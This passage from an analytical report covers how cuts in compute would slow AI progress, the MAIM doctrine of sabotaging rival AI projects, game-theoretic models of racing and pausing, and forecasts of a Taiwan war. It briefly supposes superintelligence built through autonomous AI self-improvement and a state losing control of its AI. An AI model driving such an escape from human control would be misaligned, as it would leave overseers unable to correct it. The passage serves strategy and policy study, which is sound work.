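A third model shows how much this matters. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studied rules for slowing AI down. The model covers the 18 months between when AI can fully automate software engineering and when it beats top human experts at nearly every mental task, a length taken from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the simulation above. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive over the period because the AI doing it improves. Quadrupling research compute doubles research speed,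 a relationship Gan chose as an illustration. It implies that a tenfold cut in compute makes research 3.2 times slower, just below the 80% interval for the other model.

Putting four different histories of compute into Gan's equations gives these results:

| What happens to compute at the start | Months to finish | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps doubling every six months | 18 | 0 |
| It stops growing, and nothing is lost | 32 | 14 |
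| It falls tenfold, then doubles every six months | 33 | 15 |
| It falls tenfold and never recovers | 100 | 82 |

The slowdown of 3.2 is the ratio of the last row to the second, both of which hold compute constant. The same tenfold loss delays the finish by 15 months if new chips keep arriving and by nearly seven years if they don't. Stopping growth without destroying anything delays the finish about as much as losing nine-tenths of the stock and then growing normally, so in this model too the factories matter as much as the data centres. A larger slowdown factor would lengthen the times in the last two rows. If the finish were further away to begin with, stopping growth would delay it more than a one-time loss would.

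In Gan's model, research can speed up as the AI improves even if the supply of chips stays fixed, so a complete stop in compute growth delays progress by only 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this speedup, and in their model the same stop would eventually halt progress.

### Chip sales slowed and AI sped up

The period since 2023 provides a rough test of the proportional rule. As described earlier, growth in chip sales slowed from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, which halves the growth rate in the model's logarithmic terms. If chip sales determined the pace of progress, the horizon's doubling time should have lengthened from seven months towards fourteen.

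The doubling time shortened instead. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at about 196 days (6.4 months) since 2019 but about 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it had fallen to about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when they double every seven months.

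These results refute the idea that the world's chip sales determine the speed of AI progress. They don't show what happens when a leading developer runs short of compute, because none has. Sales are a poor measure of how much compute the leading developers use for research. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and its compute grew about fourfold in each of the next two years. OpenAI and Anthropic both took a larger share of the world's chips while total supply grew more slowly.

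The two companies cannot increase their compute faster than the world total for long. If they have a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their growth will depend on chip production, as the models assume. If a blockade began today, developers could still get more compute by outbidding other users for installed chips, but in 2030 there might be few other users left to outbid.

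But compute growing steadily at fourfold a year cannot explain a doubling in the pace of progress either. Under the proportional rule, the leaders' R&D compute would have had to grow about fifteenfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues found a constant ratio between the growth rates of compute and AI progress for 2019 to 2025 and projected it forward, but it did not hold in 2026. Something other than total compute has sped up either AI progress or only its measured pace.

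Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether it solved them, may explain the faster progress since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, attributes the faster trend to developers moving compute into this kind of training. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of total compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. If this explanation is right, developers have found a better use for their compute, and losing compute would slow their progress as much as before.

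METR's time horizon is itself disputed as a measure of AI progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A more serious doubt is whether success on tidy test problems carries over to research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Some gap is to be expected, because internal work is messier than a benchmark. The slower growth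 is a bigger problem for the models of delay, which depend on how fast horizons grow.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

AI may also be speeding up its own development. Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of their main equation because they assumed that adding more would not help much. That assumption looks weaker if AI now supplies enough skilled labour to change the pace of progress, and a developer cut off from chips might be able to use that labour to make up for the shortage.

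The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to on tasks with clear answers, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The evidence has large gaps, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

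Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in that time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR ruled out only training compute, and that experiments use compute too. The argument uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, so it makes sense for the company to give them about three times the compute. The formula then attributes 55% of the faster pace to AI and 45% to compute. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI leaves 44% for AI and moves 36%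 to compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

Tadepalli's split depends on extra compute staying affordable. AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of its use. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen only about 30% this year, though a company that takes chips from paying customers loses more than the market price. Tadepalli is probably right that compute contributed substantially, but this is an inference about what a sensible company would have done, because Anthropic has not published its R&D compute.

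Greenblatt's formula closely matches an independent guess by METR (2026), which suggested in July that AI would double the overall pace of R&D once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. The formula gives a speedup of 3.5^0.55, which is almost exactly 2. By the same formula, a developer that lost nine-tenths of its experimental compute would need researchers 6.6 times as productive to keep its old pace.

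The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for lost compute, however little compute is left, though each further cut takes more labour to offset. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Greenblatt's formula implies that σ = 1. Above 1, replacing compute with labour is easier still. Near 0, extra labour is of almost no use without more compute, just as extra drivers are of no use without more buses.

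Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a software-only explosion is plausible. In an alternative that accounts for experiments growing with the largest models, σ is about 0, meaning labour can barely substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu had only rough figures for research compute and wages, too little to show which model is right, and they propose randomised trials to settle the question.

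Newer papers have not closed the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can take over from human labour. It leaves out the compute that experiments need, but acknowledges that this compute could hold progress back. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around the shortage: researchers could learn more from small experiments, make experiments cheaper, use approaches that need less compute, or find improvements by theory alone. All of these depend on judging what is worth trying, and current models are weakest at that. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

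The same September paper explains why the past is a poor guide. Software and compute improved together for years, so progress that seems to come from clever researchers may also have needed the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high levels of training compute than at low levels. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* makes a related point about older fields. In chess programs and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, better methods contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. That would be an odd coincidence if the methods came from insight alone, but it makes sense if faster machines let people discover and use them. This history suggests that a developer short of chips would also run short of new methods, though it comes from a time when humans did all the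 research.

AI researchers run on the developer's chips, so losing a data centre in a conflict would also reduce the number of AI researchers, while a human research team would remain intact. In Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold loss of compute with the research staff intact cuts research effort by a factor of 2.8, and with b = 0.5 that makes progress 4.3 times slower. If AI does all the research and nine-tenths of the agents are lost too, research effort and the pace of progress both fall tenfold. Automation could let a developer advance faster on the chips it has while making it more vulnerable to losing them.

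## Simulated attacks on AI infrastructure, and whether the threat of them slows a race

Growth models estimate how a loss of chips would affect AI progress, but not whether a rival would cause one. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive, argued that rivals will sabotage any great power's attempt to build superintelligence alone. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.) They named this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, the threat of attack could slow the race even before any chips are destroyed.

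### Why rivals might sabotage each other

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one by starting an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research the next generation of AI without human help. It might then build weapons or defences that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. The rivals would have strong reasons to stop the project, because they could not rely on a promise that the country would use this power peacefully, and they would suffer too if it lost control of its AI. They would also have the means, because frontier AI needs very large data centres that are hard to hide, most AI companies have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

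The attacks would escalate in steps, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes as a last resort. MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

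MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it and a recommendation that governments make the standoff more orderly. They would discuss which activities would provoke an attack, avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and eventually inspect each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

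### How much delay an attack buys

A simulation published in 2026 tested whether attacks on compute could slow a country's AI development. It started from a forecast of American and Chinese compute and set a target, the effective compute needed to train a superintelligent model. It used the AI Futures Project's equations to estimate how quickly methods would improve with the available compute. Each simulated attack removed some compute from the forecast, and the delay was the extra time the defender needed to reach the target. The author estimated that China had about 14% of the world's compute and that this share would fall to 9% by the time of the attack as Washington closed off imports, smuggling and remote access.

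The simulation had three levels of attack.

| Level | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Installed compute only | Little delay, even if 90% is lost |
| Minimal | Chip production only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both at once | A similar peak delay, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

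As in the earlier calculation for a war over Taiwan, closing the factories does more harm than destroying installed chips. But an attack on production becomes less effective as superintelligence gets closer, because by then the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. A maximal attack works best because it both cuts production and destroys new chips. If factories make a tenth of what they planned and the attacker destroys nine-tenths of that, only 1% of the planned new compute survives.

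The author estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no simulated attack caused a delay of more than three years. The author has separately given a figure of about 7.5 years for an early, broad attack. These figures are compatible because the same slowdown causes a longer delay when more work remains. With a three-year delay in the last year, one year's work takes four years, so progress runs at a quarter of its normal speed. If 2.5 years of work remained, it would take ten years at that speed, a delay of 7.5 years. A real slowdown would not stay constant, but a quarter of normal speed is within the range of the earlier estimates for a tenfold cut in compute.

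Attacking early causes the longest delay, but the attacking government then has the least evidence that its rival's AI is dangerous. Once the danger is obvious, an attack causes a delay of at most three years.

Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the defender. The defender keeps building on its original schedule, although investors and insurers would probably abandon data centres that an enemy had just bombed, leaving the government to pay. The simulation also covers only attacks on compute, so it leaves out the loss of researchers or a wider economic collapse. Other assumptions favour the attacker, which always succeeds in destroying the chosen share of the defender's compute. In reality, it would have to hit dozens of well-defended sites in a nuclear-armed country.

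The author considers such an attack very difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more targets and less ability to strike at a distance. China would also damage its own supply of Nvidia chips, and an American counterattack would probably leave it further behind. Such an attack could slow AI development worldwide while widening the gap the attacker wanted to close.

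### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A country can lose half its chips without its leading AI project losing half its compute. In the simulation, a government can respond to an attack by giving nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of everything built later, to the leading company, which uses all of it for R&D. Doing this in the month of the attack cancels nearly all of the delay from a medium attack. After a weaker attack on production alone, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, so a blockade of Taiwan intended to slow American AI could speed it up.

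If the leading company has a fifth of the country's compute and uses 63% of it for R&D, the simulation's starting figure, its research runs on 12.6% of the national total. If an attack then destroys half the country's compute and the project uses nine-tenths of what remains for research, it has 45% of the original total, or 3.6 times what the company's research had before. The attacker would have to destroy 86% of the country's compute to bring the project's research back down to 12.6%.

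This reserve will shrink if the leading developers keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. If one company already had half of the national total and used 91% of it for research, as the simulation assumes for later years, destroying half the country's compute would be enough to cancel the gain from centralisation. Centralisation also takes compute away from nearly every other business in the country.

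After an attack on AI infrastructure, an American president would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept national defence orders and fill them before others. A government could use these powers to put one AI project first in line for new chips and for time in commercial data centres. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that there is no less disruptive way to meet defence needs. Those findings would be easy to make if the attack had destroyed most of the country's chips. The act also gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under government-approved agreements, which would help if rival AI developers had to pool their work.

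The act does not let the government take ownership of data centres. Its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them. No president has used it to pool computing power on this scale, and companies could challenge whether a private firm's research counts as national defence. The simulation's assumption that centralisation happens within a month therefore looks optimistic, though Congress could pass new laws quickly after an attack on American soil.

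Governments could also centralise chips to slow AI down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which countries would gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Companies could still own their chips, but inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden AI work. Gathering the chips would make it easier for a country to hand them to one project if the treaty collapsed, and would show its rivals which sites to attack. The treaty's safety therefore depends on whether inspectors could detect a change of use in time for other countries to respond.

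### Racing, pausing and striking first

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual criticism of a pause in AI development, which is that each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did. In its game-theoretic model, two states act only in their own interest, and each chooses to race or to pause. The model assigns no risk of catastrophe to pausing and a 15% risk to racing, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

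The best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gets than the loser (W, between 0 and 1), how bad it would be to lose control of the AI (C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1), and how uncertain states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

A simplified version with two equal rivals shows the main result. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a state that races while its rival pauses is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth

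0.85 − 0.15C,

because the racer wins safely 85% of the time and causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice only when C is above 2.33. If the rival races, racing is always better, because the risk of catastrophe is 15% either way and a state that pauses has no chance of winning. When C is below 2.33, both sides race. When it is above, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the two sides trust each other. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets (W = 0.7), the threshold falls to 1.33.

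The full model has two more possible outcomes. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses no matter what the other does. If one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while its rival races in the hope of overtaking it. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. This is a problem for using sabotage to keep the peace, because a successful attack on the leader would bring the rivals level.

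Roussel and colleagues also argue that people's estimates of C are rising, which makes a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters from experts and American opinion polls, one of which found that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model shows that a pause can be rational without altruism, but it does not show that governments are near the threshold.

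The model leaves out sabotage, but adding it to the simplified version is easy. Suppose an attack on a state that races alone succeeds with probability q. A successful attack brings the two rivals level again, with each at 0.5, and costs the racer a further amount K. Racing alone is now worth

(1 − q) × (0.85 − 0.15C) + q × (0.5 − K).

If K is zero, the threshold for C stays at 2.33 however likely the attack is to succeed, because at worst the racer ends up where pausing would have left it. When C is 1, racing alone would be worth 0.7 without the threat. An attack with an even chance of success then deters racing if K is more than 0.2. If the attack is 90% likely to succeed, K only has to be slightly above 0.02. The more likely an attack is to succeed, the less destructive it has to be to deter racing. If centralisation leaves the racer better off after an attack, K is negative, and the threat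 makes racing more attractive.

Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because both sides can strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize, V, that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the prize has to be worth at least 102. If π falls to 0.1, it has to be worth at least 910. Without retaliation, a prize of 2 is enough when π is 0.5. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, resembles this last case. In its account, whoever gets there first dominates everyone else, the loser cannot strike back, and waiting is itself dangerous.

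That conclusion holds only if the winner's AI can neutralise nuclear weapons. Until it can, the loser can still retaliate with them, and so can a country whose data centres are attacked. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why states would race than of why they would attack each other's compute.

The logic of preventive war fits an attack on compute more closely. Suppose a state values its present position at 1. If it waits, it thinks it will lose everything with probability r. If it goes to war now, it expects to keep a share w. It gains by attacking when w is greater than 1 − r. If a war would leave it with 30% of what it has, it gains by attacking only when it is more than 70% sure that waiting would lose it everything. If the war would probably turn nuclear, w is close to zero, and the state would have to be almost certain of losing everything by waiting.

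In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that leaders will reach that level of certainty soon. Superintelligence is still theoretical, politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. By then, according to the simulation, attacking the rival's compute would cause a delay of three years at most.

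### Would the threat work?

The case for MAIM depends first on whether a lead in AI could make a country unbeatable. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, which would make it realistic for a leading country to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. But Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expects countries to be able to protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat the matter as open.

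A disarming strike has to be nearly perfect, since a few dozen surviving warheads could still destroy the attacker's cities. That strengthens the sceptics' position for the next few years. But a government considering preventive action will weigh its fears as well as the likely outcome. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that even if AI cannot overturn the balance of power, US rivals who believe that it can may take extreme action to stop it.

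A follower might also decide that it can steal the leader's models and does not need to attack. Wildeford argues that China could very likely copy an American model's files if it wanted to, and so stay competitive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could move too fast for this to work. Stolen models would also help China less than they help their owners, because China has far fewer chips to run them on. Still, theft is cheaper and much less dangerous than bombing a data centre, so a government would probably try it first.

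The threat also has to come at the right time. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis notes that interrupting AI development prevents superintelligence only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. He worries that a recursion could take just days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. The models in the previous section support them to some extent, since in one of them 18 months pass between automated software engineering and superhuman AI. But the start of that period may be hard to see from outside, because companies are already gradually handing more of their research to AI.

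This gradual change makes it hard to say exactly what would provoke an attack. A country could keep enlarging its training runs without ever taking a step that seems to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country gains little by taking down another's power grid in peacetime but could gain a great deal by getting slightly further ahead in AI.

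Perhaps the most serious objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that the target has little reason to give in, because it loses its AI programme whether it stops or is sabotaged. This is the case where K is zero in the simplified model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. It would also reveal its intentions, giving its rivals a justification for stronger measures.

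That reply shows that the threat would cause some delay, but not that it would prevent a race. The simulation suggests the delay would be temporary. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same conclusion from a different argument, that some AI progress does not depend on big clusters in known places. They support deterrence as one alternative to racing, but expect it to slow AI rather than stop it for good.

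Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts rough probabilities on the argument, assuming that America leads and China considers sabotage. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if America alone has superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that America then backs down instead of risking a world war. The product is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more.

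By Delaney's own definitions, that chance should be 42%, the combined probability of the first two steps, because the second step already includes a six-month delay. The 25% is the chance that China's sabotage causes a delay and America then gives way. The remaining 17% covers cases in which America keeps racing after an effective attack, which are probably the most dangerous. These figures are one person's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps influence each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to escalate.

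### When a threat produces restraint, and when haste

A threat of attack is more likely to produce restraint if the threatened country can end the danger by stopping. It has to know roughly what would provoke an attack, its rivals have to be able to see that it has stopped, and it needs some assurance that they are not racing ahead. Delaney argues that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI in return, which would make it easier for Washington to agree to a settlement. Without inspections, neither side could trust the deal for long.

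Openness also has risks. Roussel and colleagues describe an early result by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make catastrophe more likely, because a state that sees a close competitor has more reason to cut corners on safety. Inspections could therefore encourage a race if they revealed how capable each side's models were. Checking only how chips are used would reveal less.

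A country is more likely to rush if it thinks it can finish before an attack, or soon after one. A developer that is a few months from superintelligence and expects an attack to set it back by up to three years has a strong reason to hurry, and to hide how close it is. If the threat is to big data centres, the developer also has a reason to spread its chips over many sites or protect them in fortified ones, even though it would lose some efficiency. Iraq reacted similarly after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, moving its nuclear work into a larger secret programme.

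Fortification could also make a later conflict more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear escalation. For the same reason, Delaney suggests that governments that want MAIM to work should build data centres far from cities and military bases, and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Those that would rather see America race should instead fortify data centres and promise severe retaliation.

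So far, American policy advice leans towards preventing sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing American models or attacking American AI infrastructure. The strategy would combine a detailed, mostly secret plan for the government's response with a short, deliberately vague public warning, and might include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. It is sensible protection against theft, but it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side remaining vulnerable. Each government would like to be able to sabotage the other's AI without being vulnerable itself, and if both pursue that aim, the standoff becomes less stable.

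The leading country could also try to reduce its rivals' fear. Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. But a country with an overwhelming advantage could break its promises without consequences. Delaney mentions a possible solution, training the AI itself to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a version without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a limit, and a rival would need a way to check that the training had worked.

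Timing also matters, because a peacetime threat leaves room to negotiate that a wartime attack does not. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what would happen if American or Chinese leaders first became alarmed about AGI during a war over Taiwan. It predicts secret government projects, attacks on fabs and data centres, and little room for safety research or cooperation, though heavy sabotage on both sides could also delay AGI significantly. Attacks on data centres have already happened in the Gulf, during a war that was not about AI.

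How countries use a delay therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. A three-year delay in reaching superintelligence could make advanced AI less dangerous if countries spent it on inspections and joint safety research, but more dangerous if they spent it rebuilding in secret, under military control and with the enemy's last attack in mind.

### Do chokepoints deter war?

Taiwan's supposed "silicon shield" relies on a different kind of deterrence, in which an attacker holds back because it needs the island's chips. But an attack would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones, so a Chinese leader who cared more about the AI race than about China's own supply of chips might see that as a reason to attack.

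Economic dependence has not reliably kept the peace. Britain was one of Germany's largest export markets when the two went to war in 1914. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although Europe was the main customer for its gas. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off sales in the summer of 1941. As the country's stockpile shrank, Japan's leaders had a reason to fight before the oil ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

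These examples are all wars, so they understate how well dependence prevents war. Wars that it prevented are hard to study because they never happened. But the Japanese case suggests that dependence restrains a country only while it expects the supply to continue. A country that has lost access, or expects to lose it soon, has less to lose by fighting. American export controls may be pushing China toward that position, as the Lawfare article warned, though a war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to chips.

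Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would worsen tension over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The simulation gives Beijing one reason for caution, because a blockade could prompt Washington to centralise its chips, leaving the leading American project with more compute than before. But this would deter China only if its leaders expected that response. China could also use its leverage over Taiwan's chip supply without starting a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might blockade the island or take some of its outlying islands, then demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology as part of a settlement. American leaders who did not yet take AGI seriously might agree, and China could then gain ground in the race while the factories kept running.

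## Forecasts of a Taiwan war and of the delay it would cause

The main public forecasts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at about one in three, and the chance of a blockade slightly higher. Estimates of how long a war would set back the chip industry range from 20 months to 15 years, mostly because they measure different things.

### How likely a war is

Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 a 13% chance on 29 July 2026, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. Metaculus combines forecasts from users who compete to be accurate. Its *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) fell from 20% in July 2025 to 10% by November for the same deadline. An earlier figure of 22% for the end of 2027 on Manifold, where traders use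 play money, now looks high. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35% in April 2026, close to an earlier 37%.

| Event | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Metaculus, July 2025 | 20% |
| | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% |
| | Polymarket, July 2026 | 13% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Metaculus, July 2025 | 30% |
| | Manifold, April 2026 | 35% |
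| Invasion before 2035 | Metaculus, July 2025 | 41% |
| Blockade in 2026 | Polymarket, May 2026 | 9% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 40% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 70% |

The blockade figures are the weakest. Only 90 people contributed to Metaculus's forecasts, and Orrery's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* recorded about $540 of trading in a day. A blockade could also turn into an invasion, so adding the two probabilities would count some wars twice. Polymarket's invasion market pays out if China attacks any inhabited island that Taiwan governs, including small ones beside the Chinese coast whose loss would not stop TSMC's fabs.

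American officials also think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi Jinping told his military to be ready by 2027, but his anti-corruption campaign has cut the active membership of a military commission from seven to two, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. The officials expect the danger to rise if President Lai Ching-te wins again. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, goes further and calls the 2027 countdown a mirage.

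If the officials are right, the risk comes later than Metaculus users thought in mid-2025. The users' forecasts implied a risk of about 9% a year until 2028, 6% a year for the next two years and 3% a year from 2030 to 2035.

Expert surveys are consistent with a risk of invasion that is small now and larger over a decade. Kavanagh's *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (2025) surveyed 51 American specialists early that year, and about 85% called an invasion within five years unlikely or very unlikely. That result suits the survey's publisher, Defense Priorities, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy. But in the survey for the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 70% of nearly 450 experts expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That share was 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that, according to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security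 Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*.

That 70% is the share of experts who expected an attack, not the probability of one. If every expert thought an attack was 55% likely, all of them might say they expected one. The wording of the question matters just as much. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gave a "cross-strait crisis" in 2026 at least an even chance, but such a crisis could happen without closing any factories.

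Experts also disagree with the officials about how much the purges matter. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, polled 79 American specialists in December 2025. Only 13% thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force in the next two years. In the same poll, 41% thought the risk of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in the next three years had risen since a year earlier, and 24% thought it had fallen.

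### What war games show about blockade and invasion

CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for its report *The First Battle of the Next War*. In a war game, players take the roles of governments and armed forces, and the designers' rules decide what their moves achieve. China failed in most runs, but the American side still lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. So even a successful defence would probably not preserve the supply of chips from Taiwan.

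A blockade could stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports most of its fuel. The 26 games in CSIS's *Lights Out?* simulated 20 weeks of conflict and ranged from coast guard inspections of ships to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that electricity output could fall to 20% of normal. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking.

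Based on the lead times given earlier, if a 20-week blockade halted every fab but damaged none, buyers of AI chips would keep receiving them for about two months and then get no new ones from Taiwan for six or seven months. Replacing destroyed factories would take much longer, a matter of years.

Taiwan News reports that CSIS thought a blockade was likely to escalate into a larger conflict in almost every scenario. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* calls a blockade a serious gamble, because China might have to invade anyway if Taiwan held out or other countries came to its aid. Still, the American and Taiwanese experts whom Lin, Hart and colleagues surveyed thought a blockade or a quarantine (a milder operation to control shipping) was more likely than an invasion in the next five years.

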